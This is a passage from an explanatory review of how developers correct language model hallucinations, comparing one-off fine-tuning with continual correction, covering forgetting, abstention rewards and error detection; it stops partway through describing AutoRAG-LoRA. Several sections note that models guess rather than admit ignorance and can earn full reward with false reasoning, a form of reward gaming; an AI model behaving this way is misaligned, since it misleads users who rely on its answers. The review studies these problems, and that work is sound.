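# Correcting language model hallucinations continually or in one round of fine-tuning

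## What hallucinations are and how a model can be corrected

A language model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that is false or that the source text it was given does not support. Developers can try to correct these errors in one round of training before they release the model, or continually while people use it. The two approaches share most of their techniques, but continual correction also has to keep new corrections from undoing earlier ones.

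Fluency belongs in the definition because it makes the errors hard to catch. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out that older and weaker language models also produced falsehoods, but often as visible nonsense. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with. A summary that changes a friend's name from Hill to Lucas conflicts with the user's text. An answer that starts out about one basketball commissioner and drifts to another conflicts with itself. An answer that names Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal conflicts with the facts, since his mother was Dulce of Barcelona. Most recent research concerns this last kind, which is also the hardest to correct because the right answer isn't in the conversation and has to come from elsewhere.

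### From training to fixed weights

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. In pre-training, developers run trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, through the model and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Formally, they minimise the average of −log p(next token | tokens before it). This average doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence repeated on many websites gains probability just as a true one does.

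Two further kinds of training usually follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same arithmetic on a smaller set of questions with good answers, which the model learns to reproduce word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers without the resources to adjust every weight often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that can mean training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

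After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Every user gets the same weights, and only the context varies from one question to the next. The context consists of the instructions, retrieved documents and conversation that the model reads before it answers. A user who corrects a chatbot mid-conversation changes only the context, so the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless another program saves it.

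### Four causes of a false answer

In an invented example, a model says that the Lindholm museum closes on Mondays. It used to, but it now closes on Tuesdays. A visitor sees only the wrong answer, not its cause. Wrong answers like this one have at least four possible causes, which call for different repairs.

The model may never have learned the fact, perhaps because the museum is small and its hours hardly appear in the training text. Someone then has to supply them. Strong models now rarely lack well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers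 to either task were right. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. But the test covered only encyclopedia facts that do not change with time, so the result is little evidence of whether models know a small museum's opening hours.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon and colleagues also asked four ordinary questions about each fact, two in each direction. For example, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without reasoning before answering, the same strong models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. The test is strict, since a model had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recalling a fact. But the scoring alone does not seem to explain the failures, because the models did no worse on reversed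 questions than on direct ones when they could pick the answer from a list. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

A second experiment shows that much of this misrecall occurs at the start of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) took questions that 16 open models had answered wrongly, supplied the first token of the right answer, and let each model continue. Where the right answer had at least two tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made accuracy worse. The cue must give away the answer to some extent, but the models could also solve most of the questions that it corrected through their own sampled reasoning, without the cue. It worked about two-thirds of the time when the right token had been the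 model's second to fifth choice, and less than a third of the time when the token had ranked below the top thousand. That is roughly the pattern to expect if models come close to recalling the answer in some cases and lack the knowledge in others. Developers can't use this method to repair a model, because it requires the right answer in advance. But the results suggest that a developer who responds to every error by adding facts to the training data will often add facts that the weights already hold.

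The museum's case differs in that the model learned the fact correctly, and then the fact changed. The same thing happens with voting rules. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots voters' questions about ten US states in June 2026. Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 6% were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate for other reasons. Five of the six chatbots gave Arizona voters the old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, which was five business days after the election. The 2026 rule allows five calendar days. Several chatbots still said that the witness to a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered voter or a notary, a requirement the state dropped in 2024. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed, so these rates are not estimates for the whole country.

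Web search was on during that test, so search may not be enough to keep answers current when facts change. For the Arizona deadline, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find, and they advise election offices to remove outdated pages and old PDFs from their sites. An outdated answer can come from the model's weights or from a document it has just read, and new training does not correct the document.

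The fourth cause is that the model guesses when it does not know, and it occurs together with one of the others. A model without the museum's current hours could say that it does not know them, but it often guesses, partly because training and testing can reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. De la Fuente and colleagues found a related problem, which they call "false certainty", where models gave definite answers without a warning even though the rule was conditional or had recently changed. Adding facts will not fix this, because some fact will always be missing. The repair is to make the model hold back when it is unsure, but this can make it evasive, which Zhang and colleagues list as a separate fault of language models.

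### Correcting once and correcting continually

Any correction can be written as an update:

model(t+1) = U(model(t), new information)

Here t counts the rounds and U is the update procedure. U might train the weights on thousands of examples or add one line to a text file, so "model" has to mean the whole system that produces the answer, which is the weights together with any standing instructions or saved notes that go into the context. In continual correction, U runs again whenever someone finds a new error, with no planned end. One-off fine-tuning runs U once on a fixed dataset and then freezes the weights.

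Because model(t) is on the right-hand side, each round starts from the model the previous rounds produced. Round fifty therefore starts from a model that includes any damage from the first forty-nine. A developer could avoid this by retraining the original model each time on every correction so far, but then each round takes longer than the last.

Each round of correction has five steps. First, someone has to find the error. For example, a visitor might complain that the museum was shut on a Tuesday, when the model had said it would be open. The second step is to find the right answer. The complaint isn't enough to establish it, because the museum may have closed that day for repairs, but a notice from the museum would be. The third step is to store the correction in the prompt as a standing instruction, in a memory store, or in the model's weights. If it is in a memory store, a retrieval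 program copies the relevant notes into the context when a question calls for them. The weights can be changed through more training or through fact editing, which changes chosen weights directly so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Fourth, the developer checks the changed system and, if it passes, releases it as the fifth step. One-off fine-tuning applies the same steps to many errors at once, and any error found afterwards has to wait for the next model.

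### Forgetting, and the trade-off behind it

Storing corrections in a model's weights runs into catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a model trains on something new. Researchers have known about this problem since the end of the 1980s. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the seventeen sums of single digits that involve a one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the seventeen that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of practice on the new sums, correct answers to the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

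The cause is that one set of weights serves every answer. A network with a single layer is enough to show it. Let its output be w · x, each input number times its weight, added up. Training on a new example x_new, where the output is off by an error e, changes the weights by η e x_new, with η a small step size. The output for an old example x_old therefore moves by

η e (x_new · x_old).

If the two inputs have nothing in common, the product in brackets is zero and the old answer doesn't change. The more they overlap, the more the old answer changes, and nothing in the training on new examples corrects it. Training on old and new sums together would provide that correction, which is why the order of training matters so much.

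French describes many early attempts to limit forgetting by reducing the overlap. The networks did forget less, but those with sparser internal codes also generalised worse to new examples. The overlap that lets new learning damage old learning also lets a network apply what it has learned to similar cases.

This is one form of the stability–plasticity dilemma, where plasticity is the capacity to take in new knowledge and stability is the capacity to keep the old. According to *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013), a network with too much plasticity constantly forgets what it has stored, and one with too much stability cannot properly store anything new. McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with sums is the classic demonstration of this forgetting, though *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* notes that the dilemma itself is older than their result. Their network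 was tiny and knew only sums, so how much a large pre-trained model forgets has to be measured. French reports experiments in which prior training on a broad sample from the same domain made the interference disappear.

A network that gets every old question wrong may relearn the answers very quickly, which suggests that it had kept some of the knowledge. Later work found that some forgetting is more thorough. Still, a model that seems to have lost a correction may have kept some of it but be failing to recall it.

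### Four checks on one correction

If the model answers "Tuesday" to the question that exposed the error after the developer has stored the new closing day, that is weak evidence that the correction worked. Four further checks each detect a different failure.

The first is a reworded question, such as "Which day is the Lindholm shut?", because the model may have learned the correction for only one wording. Under Calderon and colleagues' definition, a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly across different phrasings. A developer can also repeat the check after later rounds to measure retention, the share of earlier corrections that still work.

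The second is a consequence: "Can I visit on Monday?" The answer should now be yes, although the correction never mentioned visiting. The voting test suggests how easily models can miss such consequences. In Utah, a mail ballot that lacks a four-digit identification number still counts if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about that rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature, but only 4 of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail explained it. The models could evidently find the information, but mostly left it out unless asked about it directly.

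Third, the developer asks something unrelated about the same museum, such as who founded it. The answer should be the same as before. Locality is the degree to which a correction leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and it is in tension with the second check. The new closing day should change the answer about Monday visits but not the one about the founder, although all three facts concern the same museum and may well overlap inside the network.

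The last check is whether the model keeps the correction when a user insists it is wrong: "I live next door, and it closes on Mondays." The model should keep answering Tuesday, but the system as a whole must still accept a real change of hours next year. The six chatbots did well on false claims about elections, refuting 91% of those put to them in English. But each exchange lasted a single turn, so no user pressed the point, and the models did best on specific fraud stories from past elections, which journalists had already covered at length. Journalists have not fact-checked the Lindholm museum's closing day, so the model has only the stored correction to weigh against the user's word.

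## What one round of fine-tuning corrects and what it damages

One round of fine-tuning has two advantages over continual correction. The developer can weigh all the data together before training starts, and people keep using the same model that passed the tests.

Reviewing all the data together matters most when corrections conflict. Suppose one visitor reports that the Lindholm museum now closes on Tuesdays and another says Wednesdays. A developer with both reports can check the museum's notice and discard the wrong one before training. If the developer instead trained on each report as it arrived, the model would learn whichever came last. A single dataset can also mix old questions with new ones, which limits forgetting.

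Thorough tests are slow, so it helps that a model fine-tuned in one round needs them only once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, covers factual errors, medical answers, resistance to manipulation and much else. A developer who changes the weights every week has to repeat such tests every week or release changes that nobody has fully tested. But the results for a model fine-tuned once stay valid only if the developer leaves its weights alone. A product's weights can change while its name stays the same, and OpenAI notes in the same report that its comparison figures for models already on the market may come from later versions of those models.

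### Training on better and worse answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good answer for the model to copy. Preference training needs only two answers to the same question and a judgement about which is better. Tian and colleagues applied it to factual accuracy in 2023. The model writes several answers to a request, such as a short biography. A program splits each answer into separate claims and estimates how many are true, either by checking them against a reference text or by measuring how confident the model is in them. The program then pairs a more accurate answer, y⁺, with a less accurate one, y⁻, and training minimises

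−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ).

Here π(y) is the probability the model in training gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave y before training. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, so nobody has to write a correct biography for the model to copy.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) addresses two weaknesses of the method. The method judges each answer as a whole, so training makes true sentences in the losing biography less likely along with the false ones. The answers also usually come from an earlier version of the model, which may make different mistakes from the model being trained.

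Wen and colleagues' method, RLFH (reinforcement learning for hallucination), is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just produced. The same model breaks each answer into single facts and uses outside sources to judge whether each fact is true and how informative it is. The method rewards informative facts because a model rewarded only for truth could score well by saying almost nothing. The program turns these judgments into rewards for the tokens that state each fact. If the model writes that the Lindholm opened in 1921 and closes on Mondays, and only the year is right, training can reinforce the year and discourage "Mondays". Wen and colleagues report that RLFH reduced hallucination on two question-answering test sets and a biography-writing task.

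*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains why training for factuality has lagged behind reinforcement learning in mathematics. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the right one. The standard tools for checking long answers split the text into claims, search for evidence on each, and ask a language model whether the evidence supports it, which takes too long to repeat throughout training. Asking a language model to judge the answer without evidence is quicker, but the judge hallucinates too.

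One way to avoid the delay is to check facts before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an answer for covering a prepared checklist of facts and for making claims that a separately trained model rates as true, with no searching during training. The checklist draws on facts that the original model could already state correctly, so the method mostly teaches a model to use facts it has already learned. That suits the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found, but it would not help with the Lindholm's new hours. A checklist drawn up before the change would reward answers that give the old hours.

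*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that reason in writing before they answer. If training rewards only the final answer, a model can earn the full reward even when its reasoning contains false statements. The proposed training therefore also rewards each sentence of the reasoning that follows from the evidence. It gives the model some feedback when the final answer is wrong, too, which makes learning steadier.

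### Making it worthwhile to say "I don't know"

None of these methods settles what a model should do when it lacks the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess, like students facing hard exam questions, because training and testing reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model that is right with probability p averages p points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. On a hundred questions where it has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about ten more points than one that always abstains, but gives about ninety false answers.

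A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold the test announces in advance. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 90% it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. At exactly 75% it makes no difference.

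Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they think adding more hallucination tests would do little while the tests that dominate the leaderboards still penalise uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training, where the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning can favour confident, detailed text whether or not it is true.

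If they are right, one round of fine-tuning suits this kind of error well. A model that learns to abstain below a confidence threshold can do so on questions nobody anticipated, whereas a stream of corrected facts fixes only the questions it covers. But abstaining depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy, so it doesn't correct confident errors about facts that have changed. A model that learned the Lindholm's old hours from many consistent sources may assign 95% probability to Monday, and it would keep giving that answer under any of these scoring rules.

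Abstention training builds the scoring rule into the reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found it unstable to state a threshold in each training prompt. Instead, the model gives a confidence p with each answer, and the system shows the answer only if p reaches the threshold t that the user or developer has chosen. In one version, the reward is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. Averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives this same reward, after rescaling.

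Under this formula, a model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is q, the expected reward from stating p is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, and only 0.20 if it claims certainty. The highest expected reward is q², so the model also gains by being right more often. The same paper offers another version of the reward that gives more weight to the extremes, where a user wants either an answer to everything or only answers that are almost certain. With either version, a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model and set different confidence thresholds.

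### New facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning a model to teach it facts it lacks can make it less reliable on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that models which learned unfamiliar facts through supervised fine-tuning began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They sorted simple questions, such as the capital of a country, by asking the model each one 20 times with different sample questions in the context. A fact counted as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested whether it still got right other known facts that they had left out of the training. Most of the figures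 come from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, a very small model by current standards, but models with 7 and 8 billion weights showed the same trends.

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-back facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. In this setting, the unknown facts caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts alone, accuracy on the held-back facts ended at 95.8%.

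There are at least three possible explanations. Training on answers the model could not have learned earlier might teach it to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. The model might be running out of capacity to store facts. Or new facts might interfere with similar old ones, as overlapping inputs do in the small networks that French described.

To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places it had known by 39 percentage points, while learning a million random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4. If a lack of capacity had caused the damage,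 the random identifiers should have done about as much. They were also just as unknown to the model as the invented names, so a learned habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer can't explain the difference.

The model may still have a habit of guessing. The experiment measured accuracy only on questions the model had been able to answer, and guessing would show mainly on questions it could not answer.

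Kaplan and colleagues also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. Before training the model on any of these names, they measured how similar its internal representations of all four kinds were to those of real cities. The more similar a kind was, the more the model forgot after training on 10,000 places of that kind.

| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on known places (percentage points) |
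|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation is close to the single-layer calculation for older networks. Treat the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each place, k, to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece by an amount proportional to

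η (k_Bergadena · k_Milan),

where η is again the step size. A single fact rarely changes an answer, but many small shifts can add up until Greece overtakes Italy. Facts that the model held with a wide margin over the next-best answer should survive longest. The risk of forgetting should grow with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one.

This explains the order of the four rows but not all the quantities. If the measured similarities were the overlaps in the formula, a million random identifiers would cause roughly 40 times as much total interference as 10,000 name-like places, but they did less damage. The overlap that causes interference must be much smaller for random identifiers than those similarities suggest, perhaps because all place names share some features that don't affect the answer. Kaplan and colleagues say that the theory predicts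 orderings, not amounts.

This result is unwelcome for developers correcting real errors, because those errors concern museums, drugs and election rules whose names resemble others the model already knows. The random identifiers, which were harmless, have few counterparts in practice, except perhaps product codes.

### Two remedies for the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, for developers who don't need the model to learn new facts, is to freeze part of the model. The model's attention layers pass information between tokens, while its feed-forward layers process each token separately and, according to earlier research, hold much of its factual knowledge. The second, for developers who do need the model to learn new facts, is self-distillation, which here penalises the model when its answers drift from those of an earlier copy of itself.

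| Training on known and unknown facts | New facts learned | Held-back known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | about 91% |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. It still learned the format, reaching 94.6% accuracy on the known facts in its training data. This method could help developers change how a model answers without changing what it knows. Abstention training seems like a natural use, though these experiments did not include it.

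Self-distillation let the model learn nearly all the new facts while losing only about 2 points of accuracy on the old ones. Simpler methods did much worse. Penalising changes to the weights, protecting the weights that seemed most important for known facts, and using LoRA all left accuracy on the held-back facts between 78 and 84%. Limiting changes to the weights does not seem to help much unless it also limits changes to the answers.

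The damage was smaller with more ordinary data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-back facts fell from 82.0% before training to 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. When a larger model compared the answers, it picked the self-distilled model's 52.3% of the time, against 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.2% with attention-only training. The 15-point loss therefore applies when half the training data consists of unfamiliar facts, and a typical round of instruction training may do much less damage.

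The experiments mostly added facts the model had never known, but correcting a hallucination often means replacing an answer the model gives with high confidence. In those cases, a penalty for departing from earlier answers could hinder the correction. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may only be failing to recall some of the lost facts, which might make them easier to restore.

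### Errors that remain in 2026 models

Developers now combine many kinds of training before a release, and their models still make factual errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published for the release of GPT-5 in 2025, reports error rates in real use with web search available. GPT-5 with reasoning got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for the earlier reasoning model o3. About 4.8% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% of o3's.

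Figures for newer models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4.2% can't be compared with GPT-5's 4.5%, which comes from a different test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the two rates changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publication and later returned to the original figures. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said the system card barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions. Astra did much better than its predecessor in both sets of figures, so the improvement is probably real. It is unclear how much of it came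 from fine-tuning, because OpenAI also changed the pre-training.

Anthropic's results show that a model's willingness to abstain affects both how many questions it gets right and how many it gets wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no sources to consult. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 would therefore score higher than Mythos 5 under plain right-or-wrong grading, but probably lower if each error lost three points. The previous public model, Claude Fable 5, showed a similar split on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on that model's release, says that it ranked first for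 recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted not knowing.

OpenAI also tests new models on errors that users have already reported. For the Astra system card, it took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model, then checked whether Astra made any factual error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent everyday use, because these conversations are unusually error-prone. The users who reported the mistakes had to wait for a later model that might avoid them.

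## How errors are found, and how repeated feedback can mislead

A correction loop can fix only the errors that a person or a program detects. Suppose a model says the Lindholm museum is closed on Mondays, but it now closes on Tuesdays instead. A visitor who finds it shut on a Tuesday may complain. Someone who stays home on Monday because of the model's answer never learns that the museum was open, so they don't report the error to the developer.

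### What users notice

Users rarely complain about hallucinations. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) summarises a study of three million app reviews in which only 1.75% of the reports of AI errors concerned hallucinations. Hallucinations may be a small part of what goes wrong with apps, but there is also evidence that people overlook them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were worse at recognising errors in more fluent and plausible answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of users who had come across hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by poor quality, a sign that is missing from well-written false answers.

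Users also give feedback without meaning to, for example by rephrasing a question or telling the model that it is wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) labelled 109 real conversations and found such feedback in more than half of the later user messages. When GPT-4o-mini was used to detect it automatically, it found only 36% of the feedback, and about 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Praise was rare, and some of it followed answers to requests the model should have refused. When Liu and colleagues used the complaints to write better training answers, the trained model improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

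A complaint is most useful when it explains what is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise answers that users had complained about in real chats. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. Another model judged whether the problem was fixed, and its judgments on these chats agreed only weakly with a human's, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern was the same for errors that the researchers had planted, where the model's judgments agreed strongly with a human's.

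Even a clear complaint may not concern an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify complaints and found that only 47.9% would apply to anyone asking the same question. The others included cases such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then wanting it vegan. Training on every complaint would impose individual users' tastes on everyone.

Rewrites can also mislead, because people edit for reasons other than accuracy. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians correct names and doses in AI-written notes, but also turn paragraphs into lists, move passages and cut repetition. A program that treated every edit as a factual correction would learn mostly about layout from some edits.

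### What experts miss

Even experts let many errors through. Biro and colleagues tested in 2025 whether primary care physicians would correct errors in AI-written replies to patients. The physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that they missed two-thirds of the erroneous messages on average. Three-quarters of the physicians had considered the drafts safe.

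Reviewers may miss errors partly because they read the model's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment used images and a simulated system, so the figures don't carry over to text. But a developer can reduce the risk by having reviewers consult a source before they see the model's answer.

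Experts may do better when an error is conspicuous. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented procedure in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, all but the least experienced. A single case is weak evidence of how often experts catch such errors.

### What automatic checks detect

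Programs can check far more answers than people can, for example by comparing each claim with retrieved documents. This method misses errors that the documents share, such as errors from the outdated election pages that de la Fuente and colleagues suspected. It can also flag a true claim when the search finds no support for it.

Another approach needs no documents. A program asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes

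H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If five of ten answers say Monday and five say Tuesday, H is about 0.69. If all ten say Monday, H is zero, the lowest possible value. A model that learned the Lindholm's old hours thoroughly will say Monday all ten times, so this check will miss the error.

A program can also read signals inside the model. The simplest are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Another comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to separate true statements from false ones. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, warn that both kinds of signal may fail when the model is confidently wrong.

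Bao and colleagues compared several detectors on three test sets. About half the answers were false, so guessing would score around 50%. The ranges below cover three small models with 7 or 8 billion weights each.

| What the detector uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 50–55% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 50–57% |
| Search tools with a fixed procedure | 52–62% |
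| Search tools and a model fine-tuned to use them | about 63% |
| Search tools and a new plan for each claim (LEAP, the paper's own method) | 66–70% |

The comparison may be unfair to the repeated-answer methods. Bao and colleagues report setting every model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. If they also used this setting for the repeated-answer methods, the model would have given the same answer each time, leaving those methods nothing to compare. The comparison also doesn't include a trained probe, so it doesn't show how accurate probes are.

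LEAP often flags true answers as false, which its overall accuracy does not show. With its best model, LEAP caught 79% of the false answers on one test set but also flagged 30% of the true ones. On the other two test sets, it flagged nearly half of the true ones.

Newer models make better checkers, at least on simple claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the same 200 claims as true or false. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and it is hard to say how accurate any checker is when two people disagree on 27% of the claims. Performance also depends on the prompt. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5-mini's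 score as a judge ranged from 0.19 to 0.65 across prompts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when most answers are right. Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers and 5% are wrong, close to the rate of major errors that OpenAI found for GPT-5 with reasoning. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones, a far lower false-alarm rate than LEAP's. It would flag 40,000 of the 50,000 wrong answers and 47,500 of the 950,000 right ones, so more than half of the corrections would target right answers.

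In general, if a share p of the answers is wrong, and the detector catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of flags that are justified is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on p, which varies with the model and the task. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 real question-and-answer pairs from 25 models. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% across 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes. The table shows the results of applying the same detector to a million items at each rate.

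| Share wrong | Wrong items flagged | Right items flagged | Justified flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4% | 251,200 | 34,300 | 88% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 47,500 | 46% |
| 1.47% | 11,760 | 49,265 | 19% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |

The last row shows the second round of a successful loop. If the developer fixes all 40,000 errors that the detector caught and breaks nothing else, 1% of the answers are still wrong, and only one flag in seven is justified. Even that is optimistic, because the remaining errors are the ones the detector missed in the first round. If the developer keeps the same detector, its flags therefore become less reliable as the model improves.

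One remedy is to flag an answer only when two detectors agree that it is wrong. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag 32,000 wrong answers and only 2,375 right ones, so 93% of the flagged answers will be wrong. However, 8,000 errors that the first detector caught will go unflagged because the second missed them.

But detectors rarely make independent mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model choose between two revisions of a faulty answer, only one of which fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% for errors it had needed the user's feedback to fix. A model may be a worse judge of errors it can't correct itself, and a second copy of it would add little. A person, or a different model with access to documents, would be a better second check.

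The developer can also look up each flagged answer and change the model only if a reliable source contradicts it. A false alarm then takes some time to check but does no damage. In one round of fine-tuning, people can do this for the whole dataset before training starts. In a continual loop, they have to do it for every new flag, which makes it tempting to let the detector trigger training directly.

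### A loop that trains on its own alarms

*AutoRAG-LoRA* (Dwivedi and Mishra, 2025) describes a system of this kind. It first rewrites the user's question, for example changing "sunlight cause cancer?" to "Answer factually: Does sunlight cause cancer?" A retrieval program then finds ten Wikipedia passages, scoring them by both shared words and similar meaning. Mistral-7B, a small open model, generates an answer from these passages.

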